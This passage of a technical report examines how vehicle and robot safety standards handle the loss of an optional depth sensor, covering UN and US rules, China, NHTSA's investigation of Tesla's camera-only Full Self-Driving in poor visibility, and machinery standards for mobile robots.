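ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. At Level 3 a person has to take over when the system asks, while a Level 4 system handles its own failures. UL 4600 is an American standard built around the safety case, the argument that a system is safe. It lists topics that the argument has to address, including degraded sensors and failures that several sensors share, but prescribes no particular tests. A maker that claims the cameras back up the lidar therefore has to support that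 claim. If it claims no backup, it has less to prove but has to explain how the vehicle gets to safety when the lidar fails.

### Rules for cars with automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 is the most specific of the binding rules. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The maker must declare how far ahead the system can detect, and the declared range limits the permitted speed. The last column below applies the earlier stopping-distance formula, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

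| Maximum speed | Minimum declared range | Stopping distance by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 109 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

Except at the lowest speed, the minimum ranges almost equal the stopping distances, which leaves little margin for a late detection or for a sensor loss that the system takes a second to register.

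No system can reach its declared range in all conditions, so the regulation requires systems to detect conditions that shorten the range and compensate, for example by slowing down, refusing to switch on or handing control back to the driver. The maker describes these strategies and the technical service assesses them. The table implies that a car that has lost its long-range sensor and can detect only 75 metres ahead should drive no faster than 90 km/h, but the regulation doesn't set a separate speed limit for each combination of sensors.

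The system also has to check itself for failures. The regulation's example of a performance check is confirming that the system has detected an object at or beyond the declared range at least once since the car started. This is useful because it tests the range under actual road conditions, including dirt on the sensors. But if the lidar in a fused system makes the long-range detection, the check gives no information about the cameras, which may later be the only sensors still working.

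When something goes wrong, the system normally asks the driver to take over and gives them at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time, using whatever sensors still work. After a severe failure, the system may begin stopping the car immediately.

Regulation 157 also comes closest to requiring a test with a sensor missing. The approval authority checks how the system reacts to a simulated failure of at least one individual unit. It does not check several simultaneous failures, such as mud covering the camera and lidar together. The check also covers only the system's reaction, so one trial in which the car correctly switches modes and warns the driver would provide very little evidence of how often the remaining sensors miss a pedestrian.

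### Rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under the text published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". The system must still detect failures that affect its safe operation, including non-electrical ones such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. It warns the driver and ends the affected assistance, but unaffected features can keep working.

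A car with a supervising driver needs less evidence to support operating without the sensor, because the driver is the fallback. That argument depends on the driver noticing what the system has missed, and it does not apply to the delivery vehicle, which has nobody on board.

The American rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires the system to detect malfunctions continuously, including those caused solely by a sensor obstruction, and to show the driver a warning light. The light must also come on if the system adjusts its performance so that it no longer meets the standard's braking requirements.

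Suppose a car brakes using a camera and a radar, and slush covers the radar. If the camera alone would still pass the braking tests, the car arguably still meets the standard, though an obstructed radar may count as a malfunction anyway. If the camera alone would fail the tests in the dark, the car must warn the driver. To program that warning, the maker needs to measure how the camera performs alone, although the rule doesn't order this measurement.

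NHTSA published the rule in May 2024 and gave most makers until September 2029 to comply. The carmakers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025, so the date may move. In December 2025, NHTSA published a research report on the same problem, *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, but the report sets no requirement and carries a disclaimer that its findings are not necessarily the agency's.

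### Parking with the building's sensors

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 lets authorities in the European Union approve fully automated vehicles. It requires the system to detect failures and to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it can't continue. EUR-Lex lists three use cases for the regulation: vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking.

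In the parking case, the law lets the system use equipment in the car park, such as perception sensors or markers for finding its position, but doesn't require it. This optional input is unusual because someone other than the vehicle's maker owns and maintains it. A camera on a pillar can detect a child behind a parked van, which no sensor on the car can do. If the network connection drops, the car loses that view, and its own diagnostics can't identify the cause.

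The definition leaves the choice to the maker, who has to justify whichever design it submits. A system that normally uses the building's sensors would need a way either to park safely without them or to stop safely when they become unavailable. Stopping is much easier in a car park than on a motorway, so depending on an external sensor may be easiest to defend here. A power cut could still disable the pillar cameras and the lights together, leaving the car to rely on its own cameras without the lighting they need.

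### The UN framework of June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the broadest rules at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks the forum's papers. There are two closely matched texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, because countries belong to different agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement issue type approvals and recognise each other's. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, which does not depend on type approval.

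Neither Regulation 185 nor the GTR binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will be considered adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The GTR needs a further step in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that parties to the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, and that a party that decides it cannot do so gives notice of the reason.

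Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The delivery vehicle could fall into one of these categories if it drives on roads. A robot that stays on the pavement probably would not, so machinery rules would matter more.

The framework depends mainly on the safety case. At the forum's March 2026 session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the maker's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The performance requirements are correspondingly general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft GTR, quotes the rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Unlike Regulation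 157, the draft has no declared detection range, so a missing sensor would not visibly violate a numerical limit.

The duty to detect a failed sensor seems to come from paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation 185, which concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under a proposed explanation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the three words have no distinct meanings and together cover any failure of the system to perform the driving task within its operational design domain. The issues can be warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would perceive without a warning signal, or faults within the automated driving system.

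This reading avoids the split between functional safety and SOTIF, because a burnt-out receiver and a muddy window both count as failures if they leave the vehicle unable to do its task. Losing depth is a failure in this sense only if the delivery vehicle cannot do its entire task on cameras alone, in which case the depth sensor is not optional in that ODD.

A June 2026 amendment to paragraph 5.3.1.16 of the GTR requires the maker to describe how a feature responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the possible responses as fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions. For the delivery vehicle, fallback operation could mean driving slowly using its cameras. Redundancy could be a second lidar, and diversity could be a radar with its own detection software. Removing a function could mean not crossing main roads until the sensor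 is repaired.

A maker can meet a requirement to describe how its system responds to a sensor failure even if the response is poor. "If the lidar fails, the system continues on its cameras" is a complete description of a fallback, but with BEVFusion the system would continue with almost no detection. The safety case therefore has to state how far away, and how reliably, the remaining sensors detect people.

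A vehicle that cannot continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the framework's term for a minimal risk condition. The framework distinguishes features that rely on a person ready to take over from features that don't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, to correct a suggestion in the guidance that features that don't rely on such a person can meet a lower standard. After leaving the ODD, both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

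It is less clear whether losing a sensor counts as leaving the ODD. Sidley lists the ODD elements in the draft GTR as geography, road characteristics, weather and lighting, and other road users, all outside the vehicle. If a maker writes "depth sensor working" into the ODD, as ISO 21448 allows, a UN assessor might still treat losing that sensor as a failure rather than as leaving the ODD. The vehicle probably has to stop safely in either case, but the maker has to put the evidence in a different part of the safety case if the loss counts as a failure.

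The drafting group was still discussing what happens after the stop. A British paper of September 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), raises questions about how to define the mitigated risk condition, whether a feature should be deactivated afterwards, and what the manufacturer must then record and report. For a lidar with an intermittent fault, the answers determine whether the vehicle can set off again as soon as the lidar data returns.

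The safety case must demonstrate, through virtual, track and real-world tests, that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The framework's closest requirement to a test without a sensor is paragraph 7.3.2.14, which calls for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests. It encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the overall number, and removes earlier references to user numbers and to statistical methods for sample size.

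If a vehicle's fallback begins when its depth input fails, testing the fallback means driving without depth. But the test could cover only the few seconds in which the vehicle slows and stops, and a vehicle that continues for an hour on cameras relies on much more than its fallback response. The number of test scenarios must be justified, but there is no minimum.

Another change requires makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. This matters for sensor loss, because makers will probably test rare failures mostly in simulation. For example, a maker who used the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues would have to record that its severity levels are uncalibrated.

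Another British paper, from 30 September 2026, lists requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision in section 8, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Its options for section 8 are to keep, align, simplify or remove it. Until the drafters settle this, two approval authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence on the same sensor failure.

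Britain has also raised the idea of approving a driving system as a separate technical unit, apart from any particular vehicle. A supplier could then sell the same system to several makers, and one of them might leave out the depth sensor. The paper mentions that the requirements would be difficult to split and that legal responsibility would be unclear, and it proposes that validation still take place in vehicles. Validation in vehicles seems essential for a system with optional sensors.

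**After deployment.** Makers also have to monitor their vehicles and report problems. An August 2026 proposal would change the guidance on which failures they must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), it revises the wording on loss of redundancy and on reduced capability to perform the entire driving task. If depth input only improves accuracy, losing it may fall below the reporting threshold, even if it happens every day.

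Monitoring can also miss a weak input mode if it tracks only the average. Suppose the delivery vehicle spends 1 percent of its time without depth and has ten times as many near misses per hour during that time. Its overall rate of near misses rises by only 9 percent, which the maker could easily attribute to a month of rainy weather. A separate rate for each input mode would show the problem, but the maker has to record which mode the vehicle was in.

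### Guidance on the UN framework

A guidance and interpretation document will provide much of the rules' practical meaning. It explains the requirements for normal, critical and failure situations and introduces no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In February 2026 China submitted a proposal on sensor failures for this document, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2026), so at least one government thought the regulations needed explaining on this point.

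The UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the guidance document at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026. The working party then sent a revised text to the World Forum, which will consider it in November and could adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Regulation 185 could therefore enter into force about two months before the guidance is final.

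A further revision in November added an interpretation of what it means to perform the driving task in "real time". According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, the interpretation allows a system to combine sensor data with other information, such as a map. A map is another optional input that can be missing or out of date. It is also a poor replacement for a lost depth sensor because it doesn't show pedestrians.

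### The United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the existing safety standards, which don't require lidar, radar or any particular mix of sensors. If a vehicle's sensing proves inadequate on the road, NHTSA can open a defect investigation, as it did over the performance of Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility.

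On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period on two sets of guidance. The first concerns exemptions for vehicles that do not meet all existing standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency now grants these exemptions together with an "operational authorization", whose terms it can change as the system develops.

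Under this arrangement, NHTSA could in principle restrict the delivery vehicle to daylight when it has no depth data, and relax the limit once the maker produced better evidence. The old practice of fixing one set of terms for the vehicle's lifetime would have been poorly suited to such changes. In the same notice, NHTSA says it has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems.

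The second request, described in GlobalAutoRegs' listing of October papers, is about NHTSA's voluntary guidance on automated driving. It invites comments until 31 July 2027 on a list of fifteen possible chapters, including the safety case, system capabilities, validation methods and maintenance. None of the titles mentions sensors, though sensor loss could fit under several of them. Commenters can still ask for explicit advice on optional sensors.

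### China

China has moved faster, publishing GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. TechNode lists its subjects as the driving task, interaction with people, user notices, safety assurance and remote assistance. Sensor failure is not listed separately and would presumably come under the driving task or safety assurance. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the GTR draft with additional, more detailed provisions, so they may well be more specific on failures too.

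A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

Local rules fit the delivery vehicle more closely. Measures in Shenzhen's Longgang district, in effect since 20 July 2026, cover remote supervision and pre-pilot testing of driverless delivery, retail and patrol vehicles. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require a minimal-risk response. If a driverless vehicle is immobilised, staff must set out for it within 15 minutes. A maker whose vehicles stop at every sensor fault therefore needs staff near all of them, which is a practical reason to develop a camera-only mode good enough to drive the vehicle home.

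### Where the rules are silent

None of these rules appears to explicitly require makers to test a system both with and without an optional sensor. The failure check in Regulation 157 and the fallback tests in Regulation 185 each cover part of the testing without the sensor, but neither requires makers to measure the miss rate when the system keeps driving without it.

Still, a maker can't carry out several of these duties for a missing depth sensor without knowing what the vehicle can do with its remaining sensors. Under the proposed UN guidance, a loss is a failure if the system can no longer perform its driving task. Under FMVSS 127, the warning light depends on whether the adjusted system still meets the braking requirements. Under ISO 26262, the maker has to determine whether the loss could breach a safety goal.

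A maker can avoid most of that work by treating every loss of depth data as a failure and stopping the vehicle. The evidence then has to show that the monitor detects the loss quickly and that the vehicle can stop safely using its remaining sensors. This design is legitimate but inconvenient, and it does not cover losses that the monitor misses, when the vehicle keeps driving without depth data.

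The cheaper delivery vehicle can't use this route because it never had a depth sensor to lose. No failure provision applies to it, so its maker has to show that it meets every ordinary requirement on cameras alone. Its results would apply to the full version running without depth input only if both used the same network, trained in the same way.

Good camera-only results do not show that the system is safe when its depth sensor is working, because false depth data can do more harm than missing depth data. The rule against causing a collision applies in both modes.

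## What happened after Tesla removed radar from its cars?

American safety standards don't require a particular mix of sensors, so Tesla needed no approval to stop using radar in 2021. The change affected both new cars and those already on the road. The regulator later investigated how the remaining cameras performed in glare, fog and dust.

### The change to cameras only

In May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting its cars with forward-facing radar and moved to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). It dropped its ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Tesla also used a software update to switch off the radar in cars that already had it, Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports.

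The fleet therefore came to include two kinds of car that ran on cameras alone. Newer cars, like the cheaper delivery vehicle, were built without radar, while older cars had a radar that the software ignored. Owners of the older cars had bought a system that used both radar and cameras, and an update switched it to cameras alone, although no sensor had failed.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote at the time that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek overstates this as an admission that cameras with radar are safer, since Musk also wrote that adding the available radar would make the cars less safe. He could be right in principle, because a poor second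 sensor can make a system worse. Tesla could test this by running the same system with and without radar, in fog and in clear air, and counting the missed detections. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers tried to dissuade Musk, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began removing radar, and sent it to existing and new cars by software update. This runtime monitor should detect when the cameras can no longer perform properly and warn the driver. It does not replace the information that radar would have supplied, and the driver has to take over in the same poor visibility.

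The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to intervene (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the warning arriving in time.

### Nine crashes

On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. Tesla removed radar partway through that model year, so the car may have had a radar that it wasn't using.

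Carmakers in the United States must tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla reported this crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its degradation detection system the next day. After four such reports, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024.

When it closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, NHTSA counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

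In these further crashes, bad visibility seems to have kept the system from detecting either the vehicle or the poor performance of its own cameras. This would be unsurprising if both functions use the same camera images. Removing radar took away a possible detector and a possible cross-check on the cameras.

Tesla's own analysis suggests that the updated monitor would have had limited effect. If the cars had been running it at the time, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

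The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance that cars drove on FSD in poor visibility.

The next stage is an engineering analysis, EA26002, after which NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and adds the 2025 and 2026 model years. Its opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the concern to the updated version of the monitor and lists six more incidents for analysis. NHTSA is investigating these vehicles but has not found them defective.

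### The information request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The document defines the alleged defect as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, not as the removal of radar.

NHTSA's first letter in the case, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), had a broader scope, including whether FSD could detect and respond to things in poor visibility. Under the newer definition, FSD could perform badly in fog without being defective, as long as it detected the problem and warned the driver in time. Several requests still concern what the cars could perceive with each set of sensors. Together, the answers would resemble the evidence that a safety case needs for each input mode.

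| Request | What Tesla has to supply | Equivalent in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any comparisons across versions or configurations, and any tests in poor visibility before or after the 2021 change | Results with and without radar |
| 6 | The role of the cameras and other sensors in each perception strategy from 2020 to 2026 | A list of input modes |
| 7 | Which conditions weaken detection, which ones the system recognises and which it cannot | The limits of each mode, including silent losses |
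| 8 | Detection and classification distances, and accuracy of relative speed, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The performance of each mode in each condition |
| 15 | Correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the monitor | The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates |

The 2020 start date matters because Tesla still used radar then. A full answer to request 8 could show how far away the radar and the cameras each detected objects in fog. The request also covers FSD as a whole, so Tesla may have to supply figures for the radar and cameras together.

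Tesla may not have those figures. The agency will accept comparable test data instead or, failing that, an explanation of how performance should differ from ideal conditions. For request 5, it wants comparisons only "if they exist". A maker can easily compare performance with and without a sensor before withdrawing it. Five years later, the software has changed and newer cars have no radar, so the agency has to rely on whatever tests the maker ran.

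Request 7 also covers the delays between an obscurity coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert, and disengagement. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h enters a dust cloud. The monitor takes 1 second to recognise it, the alert follows half a second later, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to understand and brake. The car covers 120 metres before it starts to slow, and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 90 metres. It would hit a stopped vehicle 100 metres into the cloud at full speed, even though the monitor had worked and the driver was responding.

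An attentive driver would slow down without waiting for the alert, but NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, even if FSD handed control back just before impact.

The agency also requests any studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. It asks about changes meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections. A driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have had a good reason to make the alert less intrusive, since drivers learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

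The list also includes fifteen public statements by Tesla and Musk, including the claim that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla has to state whether each one fits the capabilities the system has demonstrated. For the whiteout claim, Tesla in effect has to say whether the system's operational design domain includes whiteouts.

### "Radar Saves Us"

Request 4 concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a camera-only system. The agency asks for the related emails and meeting notes, the test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

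The document's contents are not public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. The agency's description makes this plausible, but a document with that title could also be a collection of individual incidents or one engineer's proposal. Even a careful analysis might concern a different radar from the one Tesla removed. The test records would be more informative than the title, especially if they include cases in which radar caused errors.

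### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla made its most specific technical claim on an earnings call in April 2025, when it said it had developed a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network uses the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. If so, it could recover detail that processing can lose in very bright areas, but not where the light has saturated the sensor.

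It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera, and the alleged defect covers those conditions too. In July 2026 the agency was still asking which cars had the capability, how it differed between hardware versions, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

Tesla also points to its overall crash record, reporting 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with its estimate of about 699,000 for the average American car, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic braking went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, so FSD's advantage over them is about 2.5-fold, compared with roughly sevenfold over the average car.

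That comparison is fairer, but it does not settle the question about radar. It measures FSD together with a supervising driver, who may have prevented many crashes. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and may avoid it in fog. Most importantly, the comparison averages over all conditions, which can hide poor results in the small share of driving when the cameras are impaired. Neither figure compares FSD with and without radar.

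### Would radar have prevented the crashes?

The public record does not show whether radar would have helped. The argument that it would have is strongest for the crashes in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, because radar works well through fog and dust and a moving vehicle returns a strong echo. Jalopnik claims that fog and dust have little effect on either radar or lidar, which overstates how well lidar works in them.

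The argument is weaker for the fatal crash because a pedestrian reflects much less radar signal than a car. Many older automotive radars were also poor at distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a road sign or a bridge, so driver-assistance software often ignored echoes from stationary objects. NHTSA's summaries omit whether the vehicles ahead were moving, and they do not show how FSD would have weighed a radar echo against camera data that indicated an empty road.

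Comparing crash rates before and after 2021 would not isolate the effect of radar either, because Tesla also changed the networks, cameras and alerts over those years. Tesla could best have measured the effect during the transition, by comparing older cars that still used their radar with otherwise similar new ones that did not, on the same roads and in the same weather. Request 5 would cover any such comparison.

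### The state of the case

On 6 August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on comparisons across configurations (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests about the role and range of each sensor were still due on 12 August.

Much of what Tesla submits may stay confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that an earlier response has no public version because Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks the same protection for marked material about eight reported incidents.

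A chronology in Digital Trends that runs to mid-October 2026 lists the engineering analysis but no recall over visibility. If a recall comes, it will probably be a software update, like Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars over misuse of its separate Autopilot system. Four months after that recall, the agency began investigating whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received it.

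Jalopnik raises the possibility of a recall that requires Tesla to turn the radar back on in older cars. But the current software uses only cameras, so Tesla would first have to train and test a version that uses radar. Cars built without radar could not use that version. For them, Tesla could improve the monitor, warn drivers earlier, or prevent FSD from running when visibility is poor.

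## How are robots that use depth sensors certified?

Tesla uses the same cameras to steer the car and to avoid hitting people, so the regulator has to ask what those cameras can detect in fog. Makers of factory and warehouse robots usually avoid this question by using separate systems. A separately certified safety sensor, most often a laser scanner, stops the robot when someone comes too close, and a learned vision system finds the shelves, parcels and route.

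Suppose the maker of the delivery vehicle also sells an indoor robot that carries parcels from the shelves to the loading bay. It has a camera and a depth sensor that feed a neural network, and a safety laser scanner on its base.

### A separate sensor for stopping

The scanner sweeps a laser beam through a horizontal plane, often about 20 centimetres above the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The maker programs a protective field, an area around the robot that grows with its speed. If anything enters the field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and the robot brakes, whatever the vision system is doing. A scanner fault or a dirty window has the same effect. Like the braking-distance check that Ferreira and colleagues describe, the scanner stops the robot for any object, whether or not it is a person.

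The vision system can request any speed and direction, but the robot moves only while the field is clear. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on depth data. The robot stops for a person in the field even if that data is absent, degraded or wrong. Bad depth data may make it pick the wrong parcel or stand idle, which costs money. The maker can sell a version with no depth sensor without revising the argument about collisions.

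This works only if the vision system cannot weaken the safety function. For example, certified functions in the motor drives have to limit the robot's speed, because the field is too short for a faster robot. Docking is harder because the robot has to drive closer to a loading station than its normal field allows, so it shrinks or switches off part of the field. If the neural network decides when a station is ahead, it can mistake a person beside a rack for one and switch off the protection.

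Robots can also fall. A laser that scans a horizontal plane cannot detect where the floor ends. If a depth camera keeps the robot from driving off the edge of a loading bay, the camera is part of a safety function, and the maker has to show what happens when it fails.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers rate a safety function by how rarely it fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 62061, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Shepard's *How to Select and Integrate Multi-Dimensional Safety Systems* lists both among the standards for collaborative and mobile robots.

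| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours per failure, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | None | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| PL b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |

The rate covers the whole chain, from the sensor through the controller to the brakes. Developers base the required level on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

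A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate five million hours annually. In a fleet that size, up to five robots a year could lose a PL d stopping function, and up to fifteen could lose a PL c one. The failure injures someone only if they are in the robot's way before the fault is repaired.

Like the hardware limits in ISO 26262, these rates count only component faults, so they leave out what a neural network misses when it is working as built. This omission matters little for a laser scanner, which only has to detect that something is there, and product tests check that it can detect very dark objects. For a learned person detector, these misses are most of the problem. A maker could run the network on PL d hardware and still know almost nothing about how often it misses people.

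### What the standards require for detecting people

| Standard and edition | Covers | Requirement for detecting people |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1, 2023 | Safety-related control systems in machines generally | A performance level for the whole function |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, 2025 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | Levels for individual safety functions; enough separation or limited contact force where people share the space |
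| ISO 3691-4, 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | PL d for detecting people in the path |
| IEC 61496 series | Light curtains, laser scanners and similar devices | Detection of standard test objects, in types 2, 3 and 4 |
| IEC TS 62998-1, 2019 | Other safety sensors, and combinations of sensors | Dependable detection in the stated surroundings |

The indoor parcel robot falls under ISO 3691-4, which counts autonomous mobile robots as driverless trucks (ISO, 2023). The standard specifies two cylinders for testing person detection, one about the size of a lower leg and one representing a person lying on the floor. A scanner near the floor can detect both, but neither cylinder represents someone leaning into the robot's path from the side.

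The IEC 61496 series is also narrow. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) ("Safety of machinery"), the draft, catalogued in Slovenia, for turning the 2019 technical specification on safety sensors into a full standard, notes that the series assumes typical indoor industrial conditions and tests for parts of adult bodies, using their shape and reflectivity. General functional-safety standards such as ISO 13849 don't have this restriction, but they give too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect the right object in the conditions where people use it.

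IEC TS 62998-1 is meant to fill the gap. The IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019) limits the specification to cases where product standards lack necessary provisions, while the 2026 draft applies whenever sensors protect people. The draft includes body measurements for children and notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. It also limits how often the surroundings may cause a loss of detection, which a performance level does not cover. The draft has no provision for "proven in use" evidence, so a maker could not satisfy it by pointing to years of accident-free operation.

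Sensor fusion has its own clause in both versions. An integrator who combines two safety sensors has to determine the combination's limits of use, detection capability, response time and performance class, then verify and validate it as a whole. The draft also caps the class that can be claimed for two fused sensors. If a claim depends on fusing an optional sensor with another, it seems to lapse when either sensor drops out, and the maker has to rely on whatever the remaining sensor achieved alone.

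The draft also treats sensor faults differently from measurement errors. A fault triggers a reaction such as a stop. For measurement errors, the sensor reports confidence information with its result, and the control system could use this information to slow the robot. The second approach would suit a depth camera that lost half its pixels to glare, if its confidence values were trustworthy.

IEC members voted on the draft until 1 May 2026, and the catalogue gives September 2027 as its publication date, so the details may change.

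### How far away the robot must detect a person

ISO 13855 turns the speed of a system's reaction into a distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

*S* is the separation distance, *K* is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 metres per second when walking, 2 for a reaching hand) and *T* is the total time from detection until the robot stops. *D_DS* allows for the body reaching past the point where the sensor detects it, and *Z* covers measurement uncertainty and similar effects.

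For a moving machine the standard adds *S_M*, the distance that the machine itself covers. This case is new in the 2024 edition, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), and applies when nobody knows which way the person will walk. Pilz gives

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_s²

where *v₀* is the machine's speed, *d* its braking deceleration, *t_m* the braking time, *a* its possible acceleration and *t_s* the response time of the safety control system. For a robot already at top speed, *a* is zero, and *S_M* is the ordinary stopping distance used earlier for cars.

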